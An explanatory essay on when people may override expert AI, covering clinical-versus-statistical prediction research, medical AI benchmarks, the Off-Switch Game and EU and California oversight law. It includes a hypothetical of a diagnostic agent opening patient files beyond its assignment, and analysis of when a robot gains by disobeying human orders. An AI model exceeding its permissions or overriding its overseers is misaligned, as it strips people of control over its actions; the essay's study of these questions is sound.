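# When humans may override an expert AI: authority, contrary evidence and disagreement among experts

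## What overriding an expert AI means

To override an AI system is to replace or reverse its decision or recommendation in a particular case. Suppose a physician reads a chest scan as normal, but an AI system marks it as abnormal, with a probable early tumour. The system's track record, which is its measured rate of correct judgments on similar scans, is at least as good as that of qualified radiologists. A system that meets this standard on a defined task is an expert AI. The physician is the reviewer, the person who sees the system's output and has the power to override it, in this case by sending the patient home.

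The disagreement raises three questions. The first is whether the decision belongs to the physician, the hospital, the patient or, by default, the system. The second is what evidence that party would need to be entitled to set aside a judgment that is usually right. The third is what follows if two colleagues look at the scan and one agrees with the AI while the other agrees with the physician.

### Overrides, pauses, appeals and shutdowns

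An override is only one possible response to an AI's finding. The physician can order a second scan and hold back the finding until the result arrives. This is a pause, because nobody has yet replaced the finding with another decision. The patient can appeal by asking someone else to re-examine a decision already made, and the appeal may lead to an override or leave the decision unchanged. The hospital can also shut the system down for all patients.

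These actions call for different evidence. A pause needs only a reason to think that more checking is worth the delay. An override needs contrary evidence, information that makes it more likely that the AI is wrong about this patient. A shutdown turns on the track record itself. One blurred scan is no reason to withdraw a system that performs well, whereas a run of missed tumours after the hospital buys a new scanner might be, even if no single miss looked suspicious at the time. A hospital that gives its physicians an override button and no pause button will probably get overrides from people who only wanted a second look. (A pause is not always the cautious choice, though. Pausing a recommendation to release a defendant keeps the defendant in jail.)

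Authority to override an AI is also different from good reason to do so. A law, an employer or a professional code gives somebody authority in advance, while good reason depends on the case. A physician with full authority may override the AI because she dislikes being contradicted, and a porter who knows the decisive fact about the patient may have no authority at all. The outcome doesn't settle whether an override was justified either. A reviewer who acts on strong contrary evidence will sometimes replace a correct AI judgment with a wrong one (a false override), and a reviewer who acts on a whim will sometimes be right by luck. The alternative to overriding is deference, which means following the AI's judgment instead of one's own when the two differ.

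### Clinicians against formulas

Long before AI was good enough to defer to, psychologists were arguing about a version of this problem, which was how to combine the facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical or "mechanical" method, a formula or table turns the facts into an answer, and everyone who applies it gets the same one.

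*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first comparison of the two kinds of prediction to a study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Burgess, which the state's parole board published in 1928. For each of 3,000 offenders, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own forecasts did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, while the count produced an answer for every one.

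Extra information did not reliably make experts as accurate as an equation. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted incoming students' grades from an interview, a personality inventory, an eight-page personal record and several test scores. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record, both of which the counsellors also had. The counsellors were about as accurate as the equation for female students and less accurate for male students.

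By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in all of them. Meehl had counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but a later correction to its statistics makes it a tie. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a retrospective on his work, credits him with showing that the two methods really do compete, which some critics thought he had made up. One objection is that good practitioners use both methods. Grove and Meehl reply that when the two methods give different answers about the same person, somebody still has to pick one.

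*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) is a much larger test. This meta-analysis covered English-language studies since the 1920s of predictions about health-related outcomes or human behaviour, provided they measured the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical one. The team found 136 studies containing 617 separate comparisons, on matters from psychiatric diagnosis to parole violation and the bankruptcy of firms. Both methods had to predict for the same people, which excluded studies that let clinicians skip the hard cases. Both also had to use the same information, or one had to use a subset of the other's. No formula had more information than the clinician, and in most of the studies the clinician had more, so any bias from this difference favoured the humans. The team took the median difference in accuracy within each study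 and counted a clear win only where the gap was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Years of training and experience made little or no difference. The few studies in which clinicians did better had no field or profession in common, so it would be hard to base an override rule on a list of areas where experts reliably do better.

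However, the advantage is easy to overstate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula, since it usually costs less. That rule makes sense for an institution choosing one method for all its cases, but it is less useful to a reviewer, because two methods can be equally accurate on average while being right about different people.

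Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, raises a different objection, that the studies tested single, discrete decisions in laboratory-like conditions and that attempts to bring actuarial techniques into clinical practice have generally failed. This is a serious objection in the case of the physician with the scan, whose job includes deciding what to do next and when to look again, but it is much weaker against the narrower claim that a formula usually does as well as the expert or better on a single well-defined prediction.

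### The broken leg

Meehl thought that experts should sometimes depart from the formula. He imagined an equation that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should abandon that estimate. A "broken-leg case" now means one in which the human knows a rare, decisive fact that the system did not take into account.

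Four features of the example justify overriding the formula. The fact is private, in that the human has it and the formula does not. It is rare, which is why nobody built it into the equation. Anyone can check it. Its effect on the evening's plans is also almost certain, even without a theory of the professor's personality. A parole officer's feeling that an applicant is sincere is private too, but it has none of the other features. For the physician with the scan, a comparable fact would be an image from ten years ago, never loaded into the system, that shows the same shadow unchanged.

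Real exceptions to a statistical prediction, known as "broken leg" cases, are rarer than they seem to the person looking for them. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research in which clinicians saw a statistical conclusion and could depart from it. The clinicians made too many exceptions and so overturned more correct conclusions than wrong ones. The paper leaves open the possibility that clinicians would gain something by departing from the formula much less often.

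Suppose that an AI reads 90 of every 100 scans correctly and a physician reads 85 correctly, that each scan is either normal or abnormal, and that the two disagree on 15. The AI must then be right in 10 of the disagreements and the physician in 5. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, the pair gets 85 right and the AI's advantage disappears. If she overrides it only in the 5 cases where she is right, the pair gets 95. The benefit of overriding therefore depends on whether she can tell those 5 cases from the other 10. Her own reading of the scan can't tell her, since she disagrees with the AI in all 15, so she needs something else, like the old image. Contrary evidence is clear if it is strong enough to outweigh the AI's track record, given the harm each kind of mistake would do. How strong it must be requires a separate calculation.

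### Where expert AI stands

The formulas in the older literature used a short list of facts that a human had already collected. Some current systems also collect the facts themselves. One is MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), which Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues presented in Nature in June 2026. It takes a patient's history by chat, orders tests, interprets the results and draws up a treatment plan, choosing among more than 85,000 possible actions. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that MIRA's average diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six physicians from several specialities.

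The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that the direct comparison covered 311 cases. It attributes the 78.1% to four specialists and gives 71.1% for a more mixed group of physicians. The two accounts conflict on who the humans were, though MIRA leads in both. The physicians had the same clinical toolkit as the AI, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), so the comparison was even in that respect. Jakob Kather, who led the project, does not take the result as a reason to transfer authority to the AI. He compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says that ultimate responsibility "will always remain with the physicians".

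Two other medical systems have also matched or outperformed physicians. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) was compared with 21 primary care physicians across 100 scenarios, each spanning several visits. Nature Asia reports that it matched them in management reasoning, meaning decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up, and that its plans were more precise and followed clinical guidelines more closely. The Next Web's *How an AI system beat experienced doctors at diagnosing rare diseases* reports that DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, named the right disease with its first suggestion 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for five physicians who each had more than a decade of practice.

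These are respectable grounds for calling the systems expert on the tasks tested, but weaker grounds for deferring to them in the care of real patients. In the studies, MIRA and AMIE dealt only with simulated patients and only in text, as The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* points out, and their developers say that neither is ready for real medicine. MIRA's virtual patients were AI agents answering from documented histories. Their answers may well have fewer gaps and contradictions than what a frightened person says in an emergency department. The MIRA team concedes this limitation, according to 赵 in *《自然》刊登研究：AI在给出诊断和治疗决策可以媲美甚至超越医生*, a Chinese-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

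The design also limits what the test can show about overrides. A physician who can only exchange text with a simulated patient cannot notice a smell of alcohol, a limp or a relative shaking her head. The older studies mostly gave the human more information than the formula. A test that gives both sides the same tools and text compares their reasoning more fairly, but it removes most of the private information that could produce a broken-leg case. The figures therefore show who reasons better from a shared record, but they are little help in estimating how often a physician in the room knows something that the record lacks.

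The scoring treated the diagnosis documented in the dataset as correct. If the hospital's doctors got a case wrong at the time, a system would earn a point for repeating their mistake and lose one for avoiding it. A similar problem arose in a 1941 study of shock therapy for schizophrenia, in which psychiatric staff forecast the results and a meeting of the therapy staff then judged them. Grove and Meehl infer that some contamination favored the psychiatrists. Even so, among patients who went into remission, the psychiatrists forecast 52% correctly and a simple rating scale 90%.

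An accuracy rate also counts all mistakes equally, even though a missed pulmonary embolism is more likely to kill a patient than an unnecessary blood test. According to 赵, MIRA's recommendations departed from best practice for a small but not negligible number of patients. The cases covered eight conditions, including appendicitis and pulmonary embolism, so the track record is not direct evidence of how MIRA performs on other conditions.

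A test score applies only to the system that was tested. MIRA ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and The Decoder describes the base models of both MIRA and AMIE as already outdated when the papers appeared. Newer models would probably score higher, but a hospital that switches to one loses the old model's measured record and should check the new model before relying on it.

Reviewers would most like to know how often physicians are right when the AI is wrong, which can't be worked out from the two average accuracies. At 87.8%, MIRA was wrong in about 38 of the 311 cases. If we treat the physicians as giving one verdict per case, their 78.1% is compatible with their having been right in all 38 of those cases or in none. If they were right in all 38, a reviewer who overrode MIRA only in those cases could have corrected every error, but if they were right in none, every override in favour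 of the physicians' diagnosis would have been useless or harmful. The actual number is presumably somewhere between, and finding it requires comparing the two sets of errors case by case. Even then, it would only be an upper limit on how many errors overrides could correct, since actual reviewers also have to recognise which cases those are.

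## Whether humans should hold the authority to override

MIRA's lead developer holds that physicians must keep ultimate responsibility, even though his system diagnosed more accurately than they did. His position is consistent, because skill alone doesn't give anyone final authority. Even the best surgeon in a hospital may not operate on a patient who refuses. But we still need to justify a human veto over an expert AI, because wrongly overriding the AI can harm someone it would have helped.

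Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, sort the existing answers into three approaches. Under the deference approach, clinicians should follow the system's judgment when it differs from theirs. Under the overruling approach, humans should have the final say. The second-opinion approach, which Kempt and Nagel proposed for diagnosis, requires a physician to consult a colleague who is also a physician whenever the AI contradicts her.

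A reviewer can have the authority to overrule an expert AI and still have good reason to defer to it. A hospital could consistently give its physicians full authority to override the AI and also train them to hardly ever use that authority.

### Deferring to the better judge

A general practitioner who can't interpret an MRI scan should adopt the specialist's reading, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch extend this reasoning to machines. If an AI outperforms the specialist in every respect in which the specialist outperforms the general practitioner, it takes over the specialist's role, and practitioners are obliged, other things being equal, to bring their verdicts into line with it. Bjerring and Busch mention two possible excuses for not doing so: a practitioner may have practical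 know-how that nobody can encode, and a patient may have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted care.

Bjerring and Busch mainly argue that following an opaque system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They leave that conflict unresolved and do not conclude that medicine should hand its decisions over to such systems. The duty they defend is mostly about what a doctor should believe, so it could hold even if the patient keeps every right to decide what happens next.

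The duty also rests on Bjerring and Busch's generous assumption that the AI will be more accurate than practitioners and have more information than even the experts. Assuming that the AI has more information rules out broken-leg cases, in which the human knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. In a study of retinal scans that they cite, a deep learning system had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists, but the difference shrank considerably when clinicians could also use the patient histories and notes they normally have. The argument is strong for a system that receives everything the doctor knows, but for one that receives only the scan, it supports little more than deference about the scan.

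Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens (2020) among the defenders of deference. Grote and Berens describe a dermatologist who makes one diagnosis while an algorithm returns another with similar confidence. The algorithm's developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several expert clinicians, so deferring looks reasonable, as it would if several colleagues disagreed with her. But Grote and Berens find this argument most persuasive for a novice, and they doubt that a clinician can assess an opaque and often overconfident algorithm well enough to justify relying on it. Training on the opinions of several experts is also weak evidence that the algorithm is right, since the algorithm can also learn the mistakes they share. A measured track record would be a better reason to defer.

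In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) concludes that statistical superiority alone can't create a duty to follow an AI. She points out that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and that a system that helps the population overall may do worse for people with rare conditions or for minorities underrepresented in its training data. She is right that the relevant comparison is between the particular system and the particular doctor, on similar patients. But few doctors have a measured record, and a doctor's mere belief that she is above average is no reason to prefer her judgment. If nobody has tested the AI on patients with a rare condition, the case for deferring to it is weaker, but the doctor's accuracy with those patients may be just as unknown.

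### What scoring by averages settles

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the way psychologists set up the contest between formulas and clinicians almost guaranteed that the formulas would win. That would weaken what looks like the best evidence for deference, the formulas' long run of wins.

His proof takes a group of people and a yes-or-no outcome, such as recovery. Whoever makes the prediction has a fixed record for each person, written $x$, and must make the same prediction $p$ for everyone with the same record. A scoring rule $S$ assigns a penalty to each prediction once the outcome is known, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins. Now sort the people by record. If a share $q_x$ of those with record $x$ turn out to recover, the average penalty within that group is

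$$q_x S(p,1) + (1-q_x)S(p,0).$$

The best prediction is the value of $p$ that makes this smallest, and it depends only on the recovery rate and the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, the best prediction is $q_x$.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 80 of them will recover. A rule that predicts recovery for everybody gets 80 right. A clinician follows the rule except for 20 patients whom she expects not to recover. If she knows only what is in the records, about 4 of her 20 exceptions will be correct, and she will get about 68 right overall. To beat the rule, she would have to be right about more than 10 of the 20, which would mean she knew something the records left out.

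If clinicians and statistical rules work from the same record and are judged by their average score, no clinician can beat the best rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best procedure. The result holds only when the question has a small set of possible answers, the data are machine-readable, and the future resembles the past. It also applies only to the best possible rule, which no one can identify for certain until the outcomes are known. A real system estimates rates from old cases, and its estimates may be poor because data are missing or the population has changed. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades even though they lose their value within years.

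The proof doesn't apply to a physician who knows about a broken leg that the system has no record of, because the two no longer have the same data. Meehl further argued that someone can count how often she is right when she says a patient is different, and that an institution should ignore her exceptions if they do worse than the table. That test is fair for a reviewer who makes many exceptions of the same kind, but it is much harder to apply to a fact that comes up once in a career.

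Recht does not want the actuary to make the final decision. He argues that people care more about what a decision does to them than about its effect on the average, and that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no score captures. The first point is weak when a patient knows nothing about herself beyond her record, because the method that is right most often for people with that record also gives her the best chance of a correct diagnosis. The second point is stronger. If the score counts only survival and a patient also cares about staying lucid, a rule can be optimal by that score and still recommend the wrong treatment for her. Recht's proof is no argument against deferring to a system when everyone agrees how to score its answers. But somebody has to choose the score, and a system's accuracy on that score doesn't give it the authority to choose it.

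### Accountability, answerability and tacit knowledge

Many people who think humans should have the final say start with accountability. Pozzi and colleagues trace one version of this argument to debates about autonomous weapons, where "meaningful human control" is the idea that people should remain in control of important decisions and therefore morally responsible for them. If an AI system misses a tumour, nobody can discipline it or make it pay compensation, but the patient can hold a physician responsible if the physician had the final say.

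One reply is that responsibility can instead lie with the people who chose, tested and approved the system, who may be better placed than the physician to prevent its errors. Berz would shift part of the burden of justification to them while keeping the clinician responsible at the point of care. A veto can also expose the clinician to blame without giving her control. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes a clinician who remains responsible for a conclusion largely shaped by something she cannot inspect. Accountability is therefore a good reason to put some human in charge, but a weaker reason to choose the clinician at the bedside unless she has the time and information to judge the output.

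Answerability means that the person affected is owed reasons, whether or not anything goes wrong. Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argues that expertise enables a physician to give advice, but that the advice is legitimate only if the patient can, at least potentially, question the reasoning behind it. A physician who passes on an opaque recommendation can't explain why it suits this patient.

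Funer also reports the ethicist Alex London's reply that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody fully understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for years with only a rudimentary idea of how it worked, and lithium's mechanism is still obscure. A physician can honestly tell a patient that she follows a system because it is right more often than she is. This is a real reason, although it won't satisfy a patient who asks why the recommendation fits his case. The demand for answerability may also be more modest than it first appears. *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* treats explanation and contestation as options that should be available on request, with no duty to explain every decision. A physician who overrides the more accurate judgment also owes the patient an explanation.

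Another argument appeals to tacit knowledge, the trained "gut feeling" that comes from years of caring for patients. Pozzi and colleagues complain that the deference approach treats this knowledge as inferior evidence. Funer adds that a patient may be a statistical outlier, so the physician has to work out how general findings apply to the person in front of her. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, argued in 1952 that if every patient were truly unique, a clinician couldn't learn from past patients either.

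Tacit knowledge is also hard to reconcile with answerability. A physician who overrides an AI because something feels wrong can't fully explain her decision, and if that is acceptable in her case, opacity alone can't disqualify the AI. Evidence that her hunches tend to be right would support her. Experience alone is poor evidence of that, because it made little difference in the older comparisons with formulas. A hunch may still be a good reason to pause, because it can lead her to examine the patient again and find something she can name.

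The pattern of an AI's errors is another reason to keep humans involved. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes these errors as systematic, affecting whole subgroups at every institution that runs the same model, whereas one doctor's mistakes are mostly her own. Independent human judgment limits how far one mistake can spread. But a reviewer who sees one patient at a time may never notice the pattern, so systematic error is a better argument for monitoring the system and having the power to shut it down than for individual overrides.

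Overrides can also do serious harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite the crash of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They also note that hardly anyone has studied comparable harm from overruling medical AI, so the absence of famous cases is little evidence that such harm is rare. Their main complaint about guidelines that promise a human override is that the reviewer must work out when to use it.

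### Second opinions and unresolved disagreement

Kempt and Nagel prefer consulting a second physician when the first disagrees with the AI, because two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, which neither can do with an AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that an emergency may leave no time for a second opinion and that the second physician may propose a third course of action. The rule also prompts no check when the physician and the AI agree, although both can be wrong. Such a shared mistake, known as "false confirmation", may be especially hard to catch because the agreement makes the physician more confident.

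Pozzi and colleagues would rather not have a standard protocol. They think the usual approaches go wrong by looking for an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose word is a reason to disregard the other evidence. They treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence. The physician might repeat a test, look for new information or change the dose. In their example about blood thinners, she chooses a treatment between the AI's proposal and her own.

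This is good advice when a middle course exists and is safe, but a court must either release a defendant or detain them, and a middle dose may be worse than either proposal. Some evidence suggests that humans and AI contribute different things. Berz describes a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining humans and AI were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed. That result does not show that a single physician with a veto would achieve the same gain. Pozzi and colleagues may have done away with epistemic authority, but the human keeps the authority to decide throughout. In the blood-thinner example, the physician also decides how much weight to give the AI's output.

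### What the person affected can claim

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq asks whether people affected by a decision have a right to have a human make it. He considers four possible grounds: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines make state action less reasoned or less individual, and wider harms to society. He finds that none supports a general right. In his view, machines should be allowed to decide only within the technical limits of prediction. Within those limits, he thinks a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, usually deals with concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination better than a right to a human decision does.

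A risk score is well calibrated, in the narrow statistical sense, if about 30 of every 100 people who score 30% go on to do what the score predicts. Huq's right is broader than that. For example, a defendant whose bail score relies on outdated figures may gain more from a right to have the tool corrected than from a hearing before a judge whose predictions are worse.

Calibration describes groups, however, so a perfectly calibrated tool can still lack the one fact that matters to a particular defendant. Suppose the record shows that he missed a court date but not that he was in hospital that day. He needs someone who can hear this and act on it. That need supports a right to present missing facts to a human or a better system, but it doesn't establish a right to have a human make every decision. Huq's conclusion also leaves room for overrides on other grounds, since an institution may let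 its staff override a tool even if nobody has a right to demand an override.

Surveys offer some evidence of what people want, though those below are better read as records of past opinion than of current opinion. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* asked what should happen when a physician and a "well-tested and accurate" algorithm disagree about a treatment decision. Of 833 students, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail and 8.4% that the algorithm's should. Of those who answered, 30.5% agreed that the patient should choose. Students rated each statement separately, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Their opinions varied most on the patient's role.

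The students were future clinicians judging their own profession's authority, and the question didn't say that the algorithm was more accurate than the physician. It also concerned treatment, where values matter more than in diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2021 questionnaire at a single centre to support the idea that patients may find medical AI more acceptable if humans can overrule it. Acceptance is a practical reason to keep an override, since patients who refuse the system can't benefit from it, but it isn't evidence that the overrides would be correct.

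### Doubt about a system's aims

The arguments above consider only whether the AI's judgments are right. An accurate system could still pursue something its users do not want, and its track record can't rule this out, because a record covers only what somebody scored. If an agent like MIRA opened the files of patients outside its assignment while reaching a correct diagnosis, its diagnostic score would not fall. A reviewer needs no special diagnostic skill to see that the agent has exceeded its permissions, so its superior diagnostic accuracy gives her no reason to defer to it on that question.

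Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a system would have a reason to let a human stop it. A robot, which stands for any AI system, is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$. The human knows this value. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) accordingly describes the setting as a game of incomplete information. The robot moves first and has three options:

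- It can act at once, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

By design, the robot's goal is to maximise value for the human. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of value $U$, then the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

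$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}.$$

A rational human allows the robot's action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting for her decision keeps the benefits and removes the losses, so it is never worse for the robot than acting without her decision or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the expected benefit or harm gets larger.

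The result depends on the human's choice carrying information about $U$. If she presses the switch at random, waiting can't beat the better of the other two options. A reviewer who approves everything is just as useless as a check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, though fewer when the stakes are high. The gain from waiting shrinks as she becomes less reliable and the robot becomes more certain, and it can become negative. In their example, an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

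A human veto can make the decisions of an expert AI worse on average. Suppose that an action is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and that the robot correctly puts the chance of its being good at 80%. Acting at once is worth 6 on average, while waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 8. If the human makes the wrong choice 12% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still better than acting at once. But if the robot's chance of being right rises to 95%, acting is worth 9 and waiting for the same human is worth only 8.3. With equal stakes on both sides, the veto helps only if the human misjudges proposals less often than the robot makes bad ones, which may not be the case with an expert AI.

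However, the calculation assumes that the robot's 95% estimate is accurate. An overconfident system would act when it should have waited, and a system with some other aim would have no reason to consider what waiting is worth to the human. The game therefore describes how a well-designed system should behave, but it doesn't show that a hospital has one. A hospital that doubts this needs an off switch that works whatever the system calculates.

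*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a case closer to an ordinary override, because the human can order a particular action instead of only stopping one. Only the human knows her preferences, so the robot has to estimate them from her orders. At each step she gives an order, and the robot updates its estimate, then either obeys or takes the action that the estimate favours. The paper defines "obedience" as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the "autonomy advantage" as the robot's expected extra value compared with always obeying.

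A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders. The best possible robot chooses its actions by averaging over the preferences that the human's orders make plausible, and it never expects to do worse than one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model eventually learns to follow her orders only when they are the best choice. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

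This argument against a human final say depends on the robot having the right model of what the person it serves cares about. If a treatment system's model includes survival and cost but not the fear of bleeding, the system will wrongly classify a patient who repeatedly refuses blood thinners as irrational. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Superfluous features are less dangerous, because they make the robot more obedient and it still does better than one that always obeys. They accept intelligent disobedience as a long-term goal but conclude that, for now, designers should make systems err on the side of obedience.

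Both models assume that the human knows her own values, so they are a better guide to treatment than to diagnosis. A patient usually knows better than any system how much she fears bleeding, but not whether she has a clot in her lung. Neither model gives a physician a reason to trust her own reading of the scan over a more accurate one. Doubt about a system's aims supports a broad power to stop it, because someone can stop an agent that has exceeded its permissions without claiming to know the right diagnosis. But someone who replaces the AI's diagnosis with another is making a claim about the patient's condition, and has to weigh that claim against the AI's track record.

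## What the law requires of human review

Most laws on human review either give someone the power to override an AI or stop an institution from taking that power away, and they leave its use to professional judgment. Hardly any law specifies how a reviewer should weigh her own diagnosis against an AI's track record. Anyone who writes an override rule for a hospital, employer or insurer therefore has to comply with these laws and still decide when an override is justified.

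### The AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation.

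Article 14 contains no test for when reviewers should override a system. A radiologist could override a correct finding for no reason, or never override at all, without breaching it. It also has no separate provision for a pause, although a reviewer who may disregard a finding can presumably hold it back while she checks it.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is much more specific. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless the system is used for policing, migration, border control or asylum and EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate. One reviewer who doubts a match can therefore block it without any contrary evidence. The rule makes sense where a false match could lead to an arrest. If a hospital applied it to an AI that detects strokes, patients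 could lose treatment time while the hospital found a second reader.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would struggle to meet that standard if it appointed a junior doctor whom nobody expects to contradict the system.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

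Even the 2028 date is uncertain for medical AI. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a proposed revision of EU device law that would exempt AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later reinstate some of them. According to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the European Parliament's public health committee supported removing duplicate requirements in December 2026, but also wanted medical institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The committee's position isn't law, so hospitals can't yet know which oversight rules their scan-reading software will have to meet.

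The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its Article 22 gives rights to the person affected, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers what the reviewer can do. Under Article 22, an organisation may not make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone solely by automated means unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person has to ask for this, so it resembles an appeal more than an override. Automated decisions that use health data face tighter limits. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on an exception should check its current wording.

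An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

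An outside observer can't easily tell whether someone is meaningfully reviewing an expert AI. If a system is right 98% of the time, a conscientious reviewer should seldom override it, so their override rate could be almost the same as that of someone who approves everything unread. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the review is a sham, and a hospital that set a quota of overrides to prove its reviews were real would probably harm patients. A record of what the reviewer examined before agreeing would be better evidence.

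### California and Arizona

California's AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to protect the judgment of the clinicians who work for them. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), they must take "reasonable steps" whenever AI output informs a patient's care to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". They also may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

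Earlier drafts were much stricter. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes a March version that prohibited the use of AI for any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment, which would presumably have ruled out AI assistance with diagnosis altogether. By late April, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for its May meeting, the bill instead required institutions to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on it.

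Legislators weakened this requirement over successive versions of the bill (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). They first replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", then added "reasonable steps" and removed the rule against decisions based solely on AI. The California Hospital Association had opposed the stricter bill in May, when Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, urged Assembly members to vote against it. The association's *Bill Tracker* lists its position on the amended bill as neutral.

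These changes are easy to miss in a summary. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes AB 1979 as requiring steps to ensure that a provider "exercises" independent judgment, which is closer to the April draft than to the statute. Under the enacted wording, a physician who accepts every recommendation without reading it has arguably kept her ability to judge, if nothing prevented her from looking further. She may still be negligent under other law.

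AB 1979 also leaves open how much review is enough. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the physician to examine the patient's file or record her reasons. A hospital plainly breaks the ban on AI acting independently if an AI diagnoses and treats patients without any clinician. But if a physician approves 200 recommendations in an hour, the statute doesn't make clear whether the AI has still acted independently.

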